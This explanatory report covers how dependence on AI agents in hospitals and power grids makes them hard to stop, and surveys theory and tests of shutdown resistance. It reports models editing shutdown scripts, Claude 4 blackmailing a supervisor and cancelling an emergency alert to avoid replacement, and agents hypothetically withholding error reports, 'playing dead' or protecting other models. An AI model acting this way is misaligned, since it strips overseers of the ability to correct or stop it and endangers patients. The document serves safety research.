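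*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, the main study of the effect on hospitals, used internet measurements to detect which hospital services had stopped responding. It found disruptions at internet addresses belonging to 759 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, it classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Most of the services had no clinical role, or the researchers could not tell what they did.

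External measurements can detect that a service is down, but not whether a nurse had a paper form ready or a patient was harmed. The study therefore shows how widespread the outage was but provides little evidence of the harm it caused. The outage also disabled the computers themselves, while a hospital that stops an AI agent still has working computers.

The shared supplier is more relevant to AI agents. One company's mistake affected hundreds of hospitals on the same day, so a hospital that had planned to send patients to its neighbour might have found the neighbour affected too. Agents at many hospitals could likewise run on one company's model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security, expects this to affect smaller companies most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models. A hospital can also lose a model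 because of someone else's decision, as the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic models showed (covered in a later section).

### Deaths during records downtime

In *Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients* (2019), Harrison, Siwani and colleagues described the clinical impact of records downtime as still unknown. Much of the evidence since then comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment.

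*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week, and numbers recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

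An earlier working version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes the study design in detail and covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital on the day of an attack with patients discharged in the five weeks before it. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals not under attack and subtracted the difference they found there.

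The result in the working version depends on the comparison group. Deaths in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points compared with other hospitals in the same state, or about one extra death for every 130 patients, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). The rise was 1.2 points, or one in 83, compared with hospitals attacked later. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so it is unclear whether the attacks caused extra deaths or brought some forward.

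Clinical staffing levels did not change during the attacks, but clinicians could do less without their systems. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, as expected if the hospitals depended on those systems.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. However, a systematic review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cites a case in which the share of cardiac-arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals next to one under attack. Such a steep drop in a single episode probably involved few patients, but an average over all admissions could easily hide harm to people who need treatment within minutes.

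These figures probably overstate the cost of stopping an AI agent today. Ransomware can lock the patient record, the scanners and the drug-infusion systems all at once, at a time the attackers choose, whereas a hospital that stops its agent keeps access to its records and can often choose when to do it. The difference in cost would shrink if the agent became the only practical way for staff to find and enter information.

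Shutting down an agent could also disrupt a hospital for as long as a cyberattack does. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage, hospitals that use downtime procedures after a successful cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average. Restarting an agent takes minutes, but first finding out why it behaved dangerously could take weeks.

### Endoscopists after the introduction of AI

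Outages show what happens when a system disappears, but not whether people had become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) tested this in doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. They used it on some days and not on others, following a random schedule.

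The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

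In the later period, the detection rate was 25.3% with the tool switched on, about 3 points higher than with it off. That difference is the dependence. The rate with AI was still lower than the 28.4% that the doctors had earlier reached alone, though not significantly so after adjustment. If the tool caused the decline in unaided detection, the centres came to depend on it without finding more adenomas than before.

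The cause is uncertain, however. The schedule randomised which days used AI, but not the comparison between the earlier and later periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues name this as a possible confounder. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change for advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

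Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. After the tool arrived, they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused when they work alone. If so, switching an agent off on some days may not help hospitals preserve their staff's ability to work without it. The loss of motivation and focus might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell.

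The tool only marked a screen, and the doctor still did the whole procedure. The hospital agent takes over entire tasks, so bed managers would get much less practice than these doctors did. Their skills might decline more than the doctors' did, but the Polish data can't show whether they would.

### Sourbut's account of systems that are hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after British foreign-policy officials asked him whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He sets aside the question of whether a system has a motive to avoid shutdown and describes six properties that make a system hard to turn off:

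- *Rapidity*: it becomes powerful or does harm before anyone can react.
- *Imperceptibility*: people don't notice its power or its harmful effects until too late.
- *Robustness*: it has no single point of failure, so operators have to find and stop every part.
- *Dependence*: removing it would damage other things that people value.
- *Defence*: it has protection against being disabled, such as weapons, hacking ability, propaganda or legal rights.
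- *Expansionism*: it copies itself or grows, which often produces the other properties.

Enough of any one of these factors can make a system very hard to shut down. The grid agent would have at least two from the start. It acts every four seconds, and its engineers would install backup servers to keep it running through a power failure. Sourbut points out that software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw. But the backups that make the agent reliable would also make it harder to stop deliberately.

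"Too big to fail" usually means that a failure would cause substantial collateral damage. People can come to depend on something whether or not it was good for them when it arrived. Oxygen, for example, killed most existing life when early photosynthesis released it into the atmosphere, and most life now needs it.

The stopping rule already counts collateral damage as C, a cost that makes a stop less desirable. Sourbut adds that the damage falls on particular people, who then have a reason to oppose the stop. He asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system. In the hospital, the surgeon whose operations are cancelled and the vendor whose contract is at stake both have reasons to argue that the suspicion is exaggerated, while the patient whose record the agent may have corrupted doesn't know about the suspicion. The rule compares total cost with total damage, so it doesn't account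 for this imbalance in who gets heard.

Sourbut expects the collateral damage from a shutdown to have the most immediate effect on whether people can unplug AI. He thinks emotional attachment to AI systems and misplaced concern for their welfare may discourage unplugging as much as economic dependence does. That seems more plausible for companion chatbots than for a program that balances a grid. His account rests on analogies and is more useful as a checklist than as a prediction of which systems will become hard to stop.

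### Whether dependence is ordinary and manageable

On one view, dependence on an AI agent is an engineering problem, and the right response is a good fallback. Hospitals depend far more on electricity than on any agent, and nobody proposes that they do without it. Instead, they install and test backup generators.

*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that kept working while its main information system was off for an upgrade from 02:00 to 03:30. It had 1,936 inpatients, 32 emergency patients and four emergency operations in progress. Staff looked up records in one substitute program and prescribed in another. They issued 22 prescriptions, and carrying one out took just under 19 minutes on average. But the hospital had announced the shutdown in advance, built the substitutes and chosen the quietest part of the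 night. A hospital that had to switch off its system at 11:00 on a Monday because of a suspected fault would have none of these advantages.

The comparison with electricity is weaker in two respects. Equipment runs as well on a generator as on the grid, but a bed manager or an older program is a poorer substitute for an agent, and a second AI model may share the first one's faults. Power failures are also obvious, and hospitals almost never have to decide whether to cut off their own electricity because they distrust it. A faulty agent can keep producing plausible orders, so its operators have to act on a suspicion, and they are slower to stop it when stopping it would be very disruptive.

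Hospitals and grid operators can manage their dependence on AI agents, but the work costs money every year and is easy to postpone. ITPro reports a 2026 Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The figure is only a rough guide, because Kiteworks sells security software and the survey was not specific to hospitals or grids.

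A hospital that accepts the comparison with electricity can use the stopping rule to set a limit on its stopping cost. If a fault could do damage of 1,000 and the hospital wants to be able to stop its agent when it thinks a fault is 10% likely, it has to keep the stopping cost below 100. It would measure that cost in practice runs. If the result were 150, it would hire bed managers, update the old software or give the agent less to do.

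## Why an agent might treat shutdown as an obstacle

A hospital that depends heavily on an agent loses more by shutting it down. Shutdown may also make the agent do worse on its own objective, so the agent may act to keep itself running, even if nobody designed or trained it to protect itself.

### The argument in four premises

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including self-protection. He defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with its objective. The thesis is that a few such goals would help with a very wide range of objectives, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Survival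 is one of these goals because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

For shutdown, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent pursues an objective, choosing actions by what it predicts they will bring about.
2. Running serves that objective better than being off.
3. The agent can affect whether people stop it.
4. Nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

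If all four conditions hold, and preventing a shutdown would set back the agent's objective less than being shut down would, an agent that is good at pursuing its objective will try to prevent the shutdown. It doesn't need to fear anything to do this. When researchers in this field say an agent prefers something, they usually mean only that it chooses as if it did.

Any of the premises can be false. A fixed rule that discharges a battery when grid frequency falls below 59.9 hertz makes no predictions, so it has no basis for acting to prevent its own shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that has no information that people can turn it off and no way to stop them. The hospital agent differs because it writes to the record and sends messages to staff.

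The grid agent can only set targets for a battery and some power stations, but this still gives it some influence over when operators stop it. If it lets the battery run nearly empty by late afternoon, the fallback will have little stored energy to use, and operators will probably wait until after the evening peak to stop the agent.

### When preventing a stop pays

Preventing shutdown serves the agent's objective when

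p × (value if running − value if off) > cost of preventing it

Here p is how much the attempt lowers the probability of a stop. The two values are what the agent predicts each outcome would be worth under its objective, and the cost is in the same units.

Suppose the hospital agent predicts an outcome worth 100 if it runs through the night and 20 if staff stop it. Withholding an error report would lower the probability of a stop by 0.3, but the extra work and worse records would subtract 10. The lower probability adds 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24, which is more than 10, so the agent expects a better outcome if it withholds the report.

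Suppose the hospital hires bed managers and updates its paper forms, so that the night would go nearly as well without the agent. If the value when off rises to 85, the gain from preventing shutdown falls to 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which is too small to make prevention worthwhile. With these figures, the agent has no reason to interfere once the fallback raises the value when off to about 67.

A good fallback therefore reduces the agent's incentive to resist, but some incentive remains as long as the agent does better than its replacement. If the agent could lower the probability of a stop by 0.9, it would gain 13.5, which would make prevention worthwhile again. A better fallback also reduces the incentive only if the agent's prediction reflects the improvement. An agent with no data on the new bed managers may still expect an outcome worth 20.

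This assumes that the agent values what happens to patients. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may instead value only the reward it collects itself. It collects none while it is off, even if the bed managers do well.

| What the agent values | Fallback | Value if off | Gain from prevention | Pays at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service | Weak | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| The service | Strong | 85 | 4.5 | No |
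| Its own reward | Weak or strong | 0 | 30 | Yes |

On an ordinary day, staff couldn't tell these agents apart, since both would assign beds well.

An agent that values its own reward can also seek shutdown. Suppose engineers penalise the grid agent for every deviation from 60 hertz and give it no other reward. Its total reward is then negative if it runs and zero if it is off. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes earlier work by Martin and colleagues on agents with rewards of this kind, which shut down as soon as they can. The engineers might fix this by adding a bonus for every four seconds of operation. If the bonus outweighed the penalties, the agent would gain from staying on.

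### Resistance for the sake of the service

An agent in a hospital or power grid can resist shutdown even if its designers gave it a sensible objective. The objective doesn't have to be as extreme as in Bostrom's best-known example, an agent whose only objective is to make paperclips.

If operators tell the grid agent to prevent blackouts, its gain from preventing a stop is the harm that customers would suffer if it stopped. That harm is close to C, which is what the operators themselves lose by stopping the agent in the rule from the previous section. So the more customers depend on the agent, the more it gains from preventing a stop, and the more evidence operators need to justify one.

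Suppose that on a hot evening, operators suspect the agent is using corrupted sensor data and decide to switch to the conventional program. The agent predicts that the switch would raise the chance of a blackout from 1% to 4%. If it delays the handover by reporting that two power stations aren't ready, it is doing what its objective requires.

The agent might be right, since a badly timed stop can do serious harm, as it did to the patient who lost her insulin. This makes the problem hard to solve by improving the objective, because an agent that gives more weight to patients has more reason to resist a stop it expects to hurt them.

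However, the agent estimates the effects of a shutdown using the same data and learned policy that the operators have begun to distrust. When the hospital agent merged the records of two people, it treated them as one patient who needed a blood thinner. It therefore estimated that a shutdown would only do harm by delaying treatment, even though the merged records were the reason to shut it down.

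It can also be hard to tell resistance to shutdown from good practice. If the agent reports during a handover that 14 patients are due insulin before 06:00, staff need to know this, but it also makes them less likely to shut the agent down. A continuously updated list of pending work also helps with this, because the agent then doesn't have to choose which warnings to give while staff are deciding.

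Some formal definitions of good shutdown behaviour don't cover cases where shutdown itself causes harm. Carey and Everitt proposed a property called *shutdown instructability*, which, as Gunter and colleagues report, has three conditions: the agent always shuts down on request, it makes sure that people request shutdown whenever continuing to run would do more harm than good, and shutting down is never harmful. Even with a well-behaved agent, a hospital can meet the third condition only by building a fallback.

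### Agents with several goals

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the instrumental argument moves too quickly from a claim about one goal to a conclusion about the whole agent. An agent may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Survival could help with the other goals and still conflict with that one. Predicting whether an agent will resist shutdown therefore requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each has.

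If defying staff counts for 30 against the hospital agent's objective, the total penalty for preventing shutdown rises from 10 to 40, and a gain of 24 no longer justifies it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about strength of motive, noting that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy every competitor, since it may also care somewhat about people in other countries.

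The weight has to be large enough for the worst situation the agent will ever face. If the grid agent predicts that a stop would cause a blackout it counts as a loss of 1,000, lowering the probability of the stop by 0.3 gains it 300, far more than 40. Thornley similarly worries that an aversion strong enough in training could be too weak when the agent meets an unprecedented opportunity. In a hospital or power grid, the stakes are highest in emergencies, when operators most need to be in control.

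Thorstad argues against a narrower claim, that it would be hard to build competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would ruin most goals, so an agent with fairly ordinary goals has a strong reason to stop. This reasoning is less reassuring for hospitals, where a wrongly merged record threatens one patient and leaves nearly everything else the agent values intact. Thorstad also doesn't dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, which the next section covers.

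### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks which assumptions are enough to make an agent resist shutdown. His results don't require the agent to assign numerical values to outcomes.

His First Theorem concerns a moment when the agent can do one of three things: leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Each action changes only the probability of a press. Prevention costs nothing, and a press shuts the agent down immediately. The theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions:

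- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to judge its current actions.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between two prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
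- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher probability of getting X instead of Y.

An agent that meets these conditions and prefers one outcome over the other will reliably try to bring it about, either by preventing people from pressing the button or by making them press it.

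In the proof, the agent doesn't care about the attempt itself, so its three actions differ only in how they divide probability between running and being off. Better Chances then implies that it chooses the action most likely to produce the outcome it prefers. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent does nothing, 0.2 if it tries to prevent one and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. With the earlier values of 100 and 20, doing nothing is worth 60, prevention 84 and causing a press 28. Prevention therefore gains 24 over doing nothing, the same as before.

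Because preventing a press has no downside for the agent in this setting, even a tiny preference for running is enough to make it try. It would still try if a fallback brought the value when off to 99. If the fallback were better than the agent, the agent would try to get itself switched off, perhaps at an hour when nobody was ready to take over. Only an agent with no preference between running and being off can be relied on to have no reason to interfere.

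Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack a preference between early and late shutdown. It also assumes *Completeness*, meaning that the agent can rank any two prospects, even if only as equal. Thornley imagines an agent that could discover anywhere from zero to five facts before either an early shutdown or a late one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. But if it ranks three facts with an early shutdown equal to two with a late one, it must prefer three with a late shutdown to three with an early one. Of the 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, it can be indifferent about at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

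According to the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept a loss now to influence a shutdown later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and it regards a period with no discoveries as no better than being off. It will therefore give up the 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown and lets it find the 101.

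Operators can't simply make a grid agent short-sighted, because they want it to save charge at noon for the evening peak at 18:00, which is 5,400 four-second steps later. An agent that looks that far ahead might also accept worse frequency control at noon to avoid being off at 18:00.

To be sure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button, engineers have to make it violate at least one of the conditions. The most obvious one is indifference to manipulation, since they could train the agent to dislike interfering. Thornley thinks this training can be at most part of the solution. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only that, and still hide its mistakes, make misleading arguments, get another agent to interfere or create a decoy button. Nobody can yet inspect an agent well enough to know whether it has learned the general rule against interfering. A later section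 covers Thornley's own proposal, which gives up Completeness.

### What a shutdown request tells the agent

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat unpleasant things on walks but drops them when told to. The dog prefers eating them to not eating them, but it also prefers dropping them to disobeying.

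A request to shut down could change an agent's choice in the same way, if the agent gives weight to what people want. It would then no longer be indifferent to manipulating the button after a request, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The agent should also treat a request as evidence that something may be wrong, because staff don't usually stop an agent that is working well.

Suppose running is worth 100 if the hospital agent is healthy and −300 if it has a serious fault. If q is the probability of a fault, running is worth 100 − 400q on average. The agent does better to stop once q exceeds 20% if it has a weak fallback worth 20, or 3.75% if it has a strong fallback worth 85. With a good fallback, much weaker evidence of a fault is therefore enough for a shutdown request to persuade the agent.

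Hospitals stop agents for many reasons. If 19 stops in 20 are upgrades or practice runs and the other is for a serious fault, an unexplained request implies a 5% chance of such a fault. That is enough to persuade the agent to stop if the fallback is strong, but not if it is weak. Practice runs prepare staff for a stop, but they also make each unexplained request weaker evidence of a fault. Staff can avoid this by giving a reason, and Thorstad expects agents to be more likely to honour urgent requests with good reasons. But at 03:00 staff may have only a suspicion, and a faulty agent may not believe them.

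A request also can't inform the agent before anyone makes it. Suppose the hospital agent notices that a merged record lists two different blood groups. If it reports this, staff may shut it down. If it quietly deletes one of them, nobody has a reason to. At that point it has received no request, so only the weight it already gives to people's wishes can stop it. Thorstad includes leaving requests alone in his definition of the problem, but the evidence that a request provides comes too late to help with this part of it. (A later section covers the off-switch game, a mathematical model of agents that learn from human decisions to stop them.)

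### Goals that fit the training

So far, we have taken the agent's objective as given, but training only partly determines it. In a game called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favor one over the other.

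Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this to shutdown. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They then put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down permanently. Its other actions lead to states where it keeps running, including n states that it can visit repeatedly.

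Any goal that makes shutdown the best choice can be changed into one that leads the agent to avoid it. For example, a goal might give a reward of 10 for being off, which the agent collects once, and very little for each state it can revisit. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the revisitable states creates a new goal that fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training. The agent can now collect the 10 repeatedly by staying on, so it avoids shutdown. If there are n revisitable states to swap with, each goal that makes shutdown the best choice has n counterparts that lead the agent to avoid it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if n is 9.

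This fraction is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. Thorstad finds that implausible, because agents learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. He expects an agent could similarly work out that it should honour a shutdown request.

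Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal as a simplifying assumption and ask for work that relaxes it. They also assume that rewards are never negative, which excludes the grid agent that earns only penalties, and that the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present. The least realistic assumption for a hospital is that the agent can never return from the new situation to one it met in training, since a hospital agent will usually go back to familiar wards and patients after a strange night.

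CoinRun shows that the underlying problem is real, although the 90% shouldn't be read as a forecast. The goals "keep frequency at 60 hertz" and "keep frequency at 60 hertz by staying in control" lead to the same actions unless somebody tries to stop the agent. If its training never included a stop, the data would not favour the first, safer goal. Including many kinds of stop would help, and Thorstad accepts the case for giving agents more experience of shutdown requests.

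Good behaviour in tests can also carry over to real use if the conditions are similar enough. Gunter and colleagues study a setting where every near-optimal agent shuts down within N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, agents still closer to optimal will do so within N + 1 steps, unless they "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that looks like shutdown but which the agent can leave. For example, the hospital agent could end its main process while a background task kept its credentials. The proof covers only small changes, so a test in a quiet week may reveal little about a night when the emergency department is full.

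### Agents with random desires

Bostrom's thesis concerns agents whose objectives nobody knows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests it by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about its own actions as well as their results.

Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent might achieve more of its goals if it kept running, but still not try to prevent a shutdown because doing so would mean giving up something it values more.

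He then shows that an agent whose desires are chosen at random is equally likely to prefer either option in a single decision between two, so it has no general bias towards staying on. But he also finds that it tends to favour options that leave less to chance, lead to more choices later or preserve its current desires.

Keeping more choices open can require an agent to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays, it has a one-in-six chance of dying, and it faces the same choice again if it survives. Because playing can lead to many more decisions, an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

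The best reply to Gallow's result is that nobody gives a hospital agent random desires. Gallow acknowledges that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument. Once the task is known, one can compare how well it goes with the agent running and with the agent off. His result therefore weakens predictions about unknown superintelligences much more than it weakens the case that a grid agent trained to control frequency might treat shutdown as an obstacle.

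Gallow's finding about preserving desires applies to adaptive agents, because operators often stop an agent to change it. Suppose the grid agent keeps frequency very close to 60 hertz, and operators want to retrain it to accept larger deviations so that the battery lasts longer. The retrained agent would do worse by the current agent's objective. The current agent therefore has more reason to resist this stop than an equally long one for a software update, after which it would resume unchanged. Gallow grants that an agent likely to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them.

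Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a power-grid agent could accept retraining without being irrational, though it might still resist.

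## What shutdown tests of current models show

Researchers test whether current language models resist shutdown by giving a model a task, telling it partway through that it has to stop, and recording what it does next. Most of these tests use programming tasks or simulated offices, where stopping does little harm beyond leaving the work unfinished.

### What counts as resistance

*Shutdown resistance* is behaviour that prevents, delays or evades a shutdown, whatever the cause. Tests need a more exact rule to measure it. Some count only sabotage, such as rewriting the program that turns the model off. Others count anything except stopping at once, so a hospital agent that spent a second saving its list of pending orders would count as resisting. Percentages from tests with different rules can't be compared directly.

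A model's score on a shutdown test also doesn't show why it chose as it did. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a very small model choose between KEEP and STOP. According to the paper, a preference for KEEP doesn't show that the model aims to preserve itself.

Suppose staff tell the hospital agent to stop at 03:00 and it carries on assigning beds. There are four possible explanations:

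- *Valuing continuation*: the agent's choices favour staying on, whatever it is working on. It should resist even when it has no work left.
- *Finishing the task*: six patients still need beds. The agent should stop readily once they have them.
- *Misunderstanding the instruction*: the agent takes "stop" to mean that it should accept no new requests. Clearer wording should fix this.
- *Doubting the sender*: the agent treats the message as a forgery. A reliable way to check who sent it should fix this.

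An agent that resists shutdown to finish its task still fits the theoretical argument, which applies to any agent with an objective that shutdown would set back.

### The maths task

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, each of which the models fetched by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model could avoid this by editing the script or changing its permissions. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

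The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers then told the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when told that the instruction took priority over all others.

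Thorstad concludes that the problem is largely limited to one of the thirteen models. But resistance also depended on where the instruction to comply with shutdown appeared. Schlatter and colleagues found more resistance when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A hospital would naturally put its shutdown rule in the system prompt. With the instruction there, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted in 23.4% of the original runs, according to a one-week replication by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The replication got about 15% in 100 runs.

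Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, rebuilt the task and traced the resistance to unclear instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had instructions both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and it sometimes treated the warning as part of the puzzle in its written reasoning. They revised the prompt to specify that shutdown took priority over every other instruction and that the model should comply by running the command again. Gemini's compliance rose from 84% to 100%, and o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. BlueDot's replication got the same result for o4-mini.

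Two further variations help show whether the models valued continuing to run. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that shutdown would wipe them and that a newer model would replace them, and all three still complied in every run. The models also always complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. Trying to finish the task and misunderstanding the instruction therefore explain these results well, while valuing continued operation explains them poorly. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper also attributes shutdown resistance to incomplete tasks.

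A hospital can't rely on prompt wording alone, though. The successful prompt covered one kind of shutdown and named the command that would allow it. Staff who discover a merged record might pause the agent, cancel its credentials or call the vendor, and nobody can write a prompt that covers every such case.

### Threats of replacement

The best-known evidence that models might value continuing to operate comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic and others. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

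Lynch and colleagues also removed the conflict over goals. They gave the models no explicit goal and stated that the replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A drive to finish a task can't easily explain this. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of some desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and doubt that the situation was real.

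In the most extreme scenario tested by Lynch and colleagues, the executive who had scheduled the model's replacement was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers described the setup as highly contrived. They had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to reach their goals, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The results show that a threat to life doesn't reliably outweigh the other pressures on a model, but they don't measure how often a hospital agent would suppress an alarm.

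Published scenarios also become less useful as tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. Every model refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, many replies reached the length limit midway through what looked like a refusal. Newer models may behave better, or their training data may have included descriptions of the scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public tests.

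*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests a financial agent that manages a company's accounts and will lose its job if the company keeps making losses. The agent works properly in normal conditions but takes risky actions under this pressure. The paper also includes a benchmark of 1,000 such cases across different fields and roles. A hospital could create similar pressure by accident, for example if its agent read emails about cancelling the contract if waiting times didn't improve.

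Models may also act to preserve other models. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models did so more often when they had information that the others existed. A hospital that uses one model to watch another for faults should therefore test the two together.

### ShutdownMod

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, set out to test shutdown during ordinary work and to remove doubt about the sender. Elliott Thornley, whose theorems appeared in the previous section, is one of the researchers. Their method has three steps:

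1. Take a recording of an agent working on a task.
2. Cut it off at a chosen point.
3. Add a shutdown request and have the model under test reply as though it had done the work so far.

Before the request to stop arrives, the model receives a short identifier for the trusted operator's cryptographic key. When the request arrives, the model can stop, defer, reject it or have a separate program check whether the request's signature matches. A model that stops without this check has still complied.

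The six requests differ in the reason they give:

- A direct order to stop now.
- An emergency halt ordered by a human overseer.
- A production outage that needs the agent's computing resources.
- A shutdown signal from a scheduler.
- A cancelled task whose results nobody will use.
- A warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, meaning the amount of text it may process.

Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). They planned 63,000 tests, with ten stopping points for each recording and request.

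| Model | Non-compliant, SWE-bench | Non-compliant, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliant, SWE-chat | Stopped, Terminal-Bench, signed requests | Stopped, Terminal-Bench, unsigned requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% | 70.9% |
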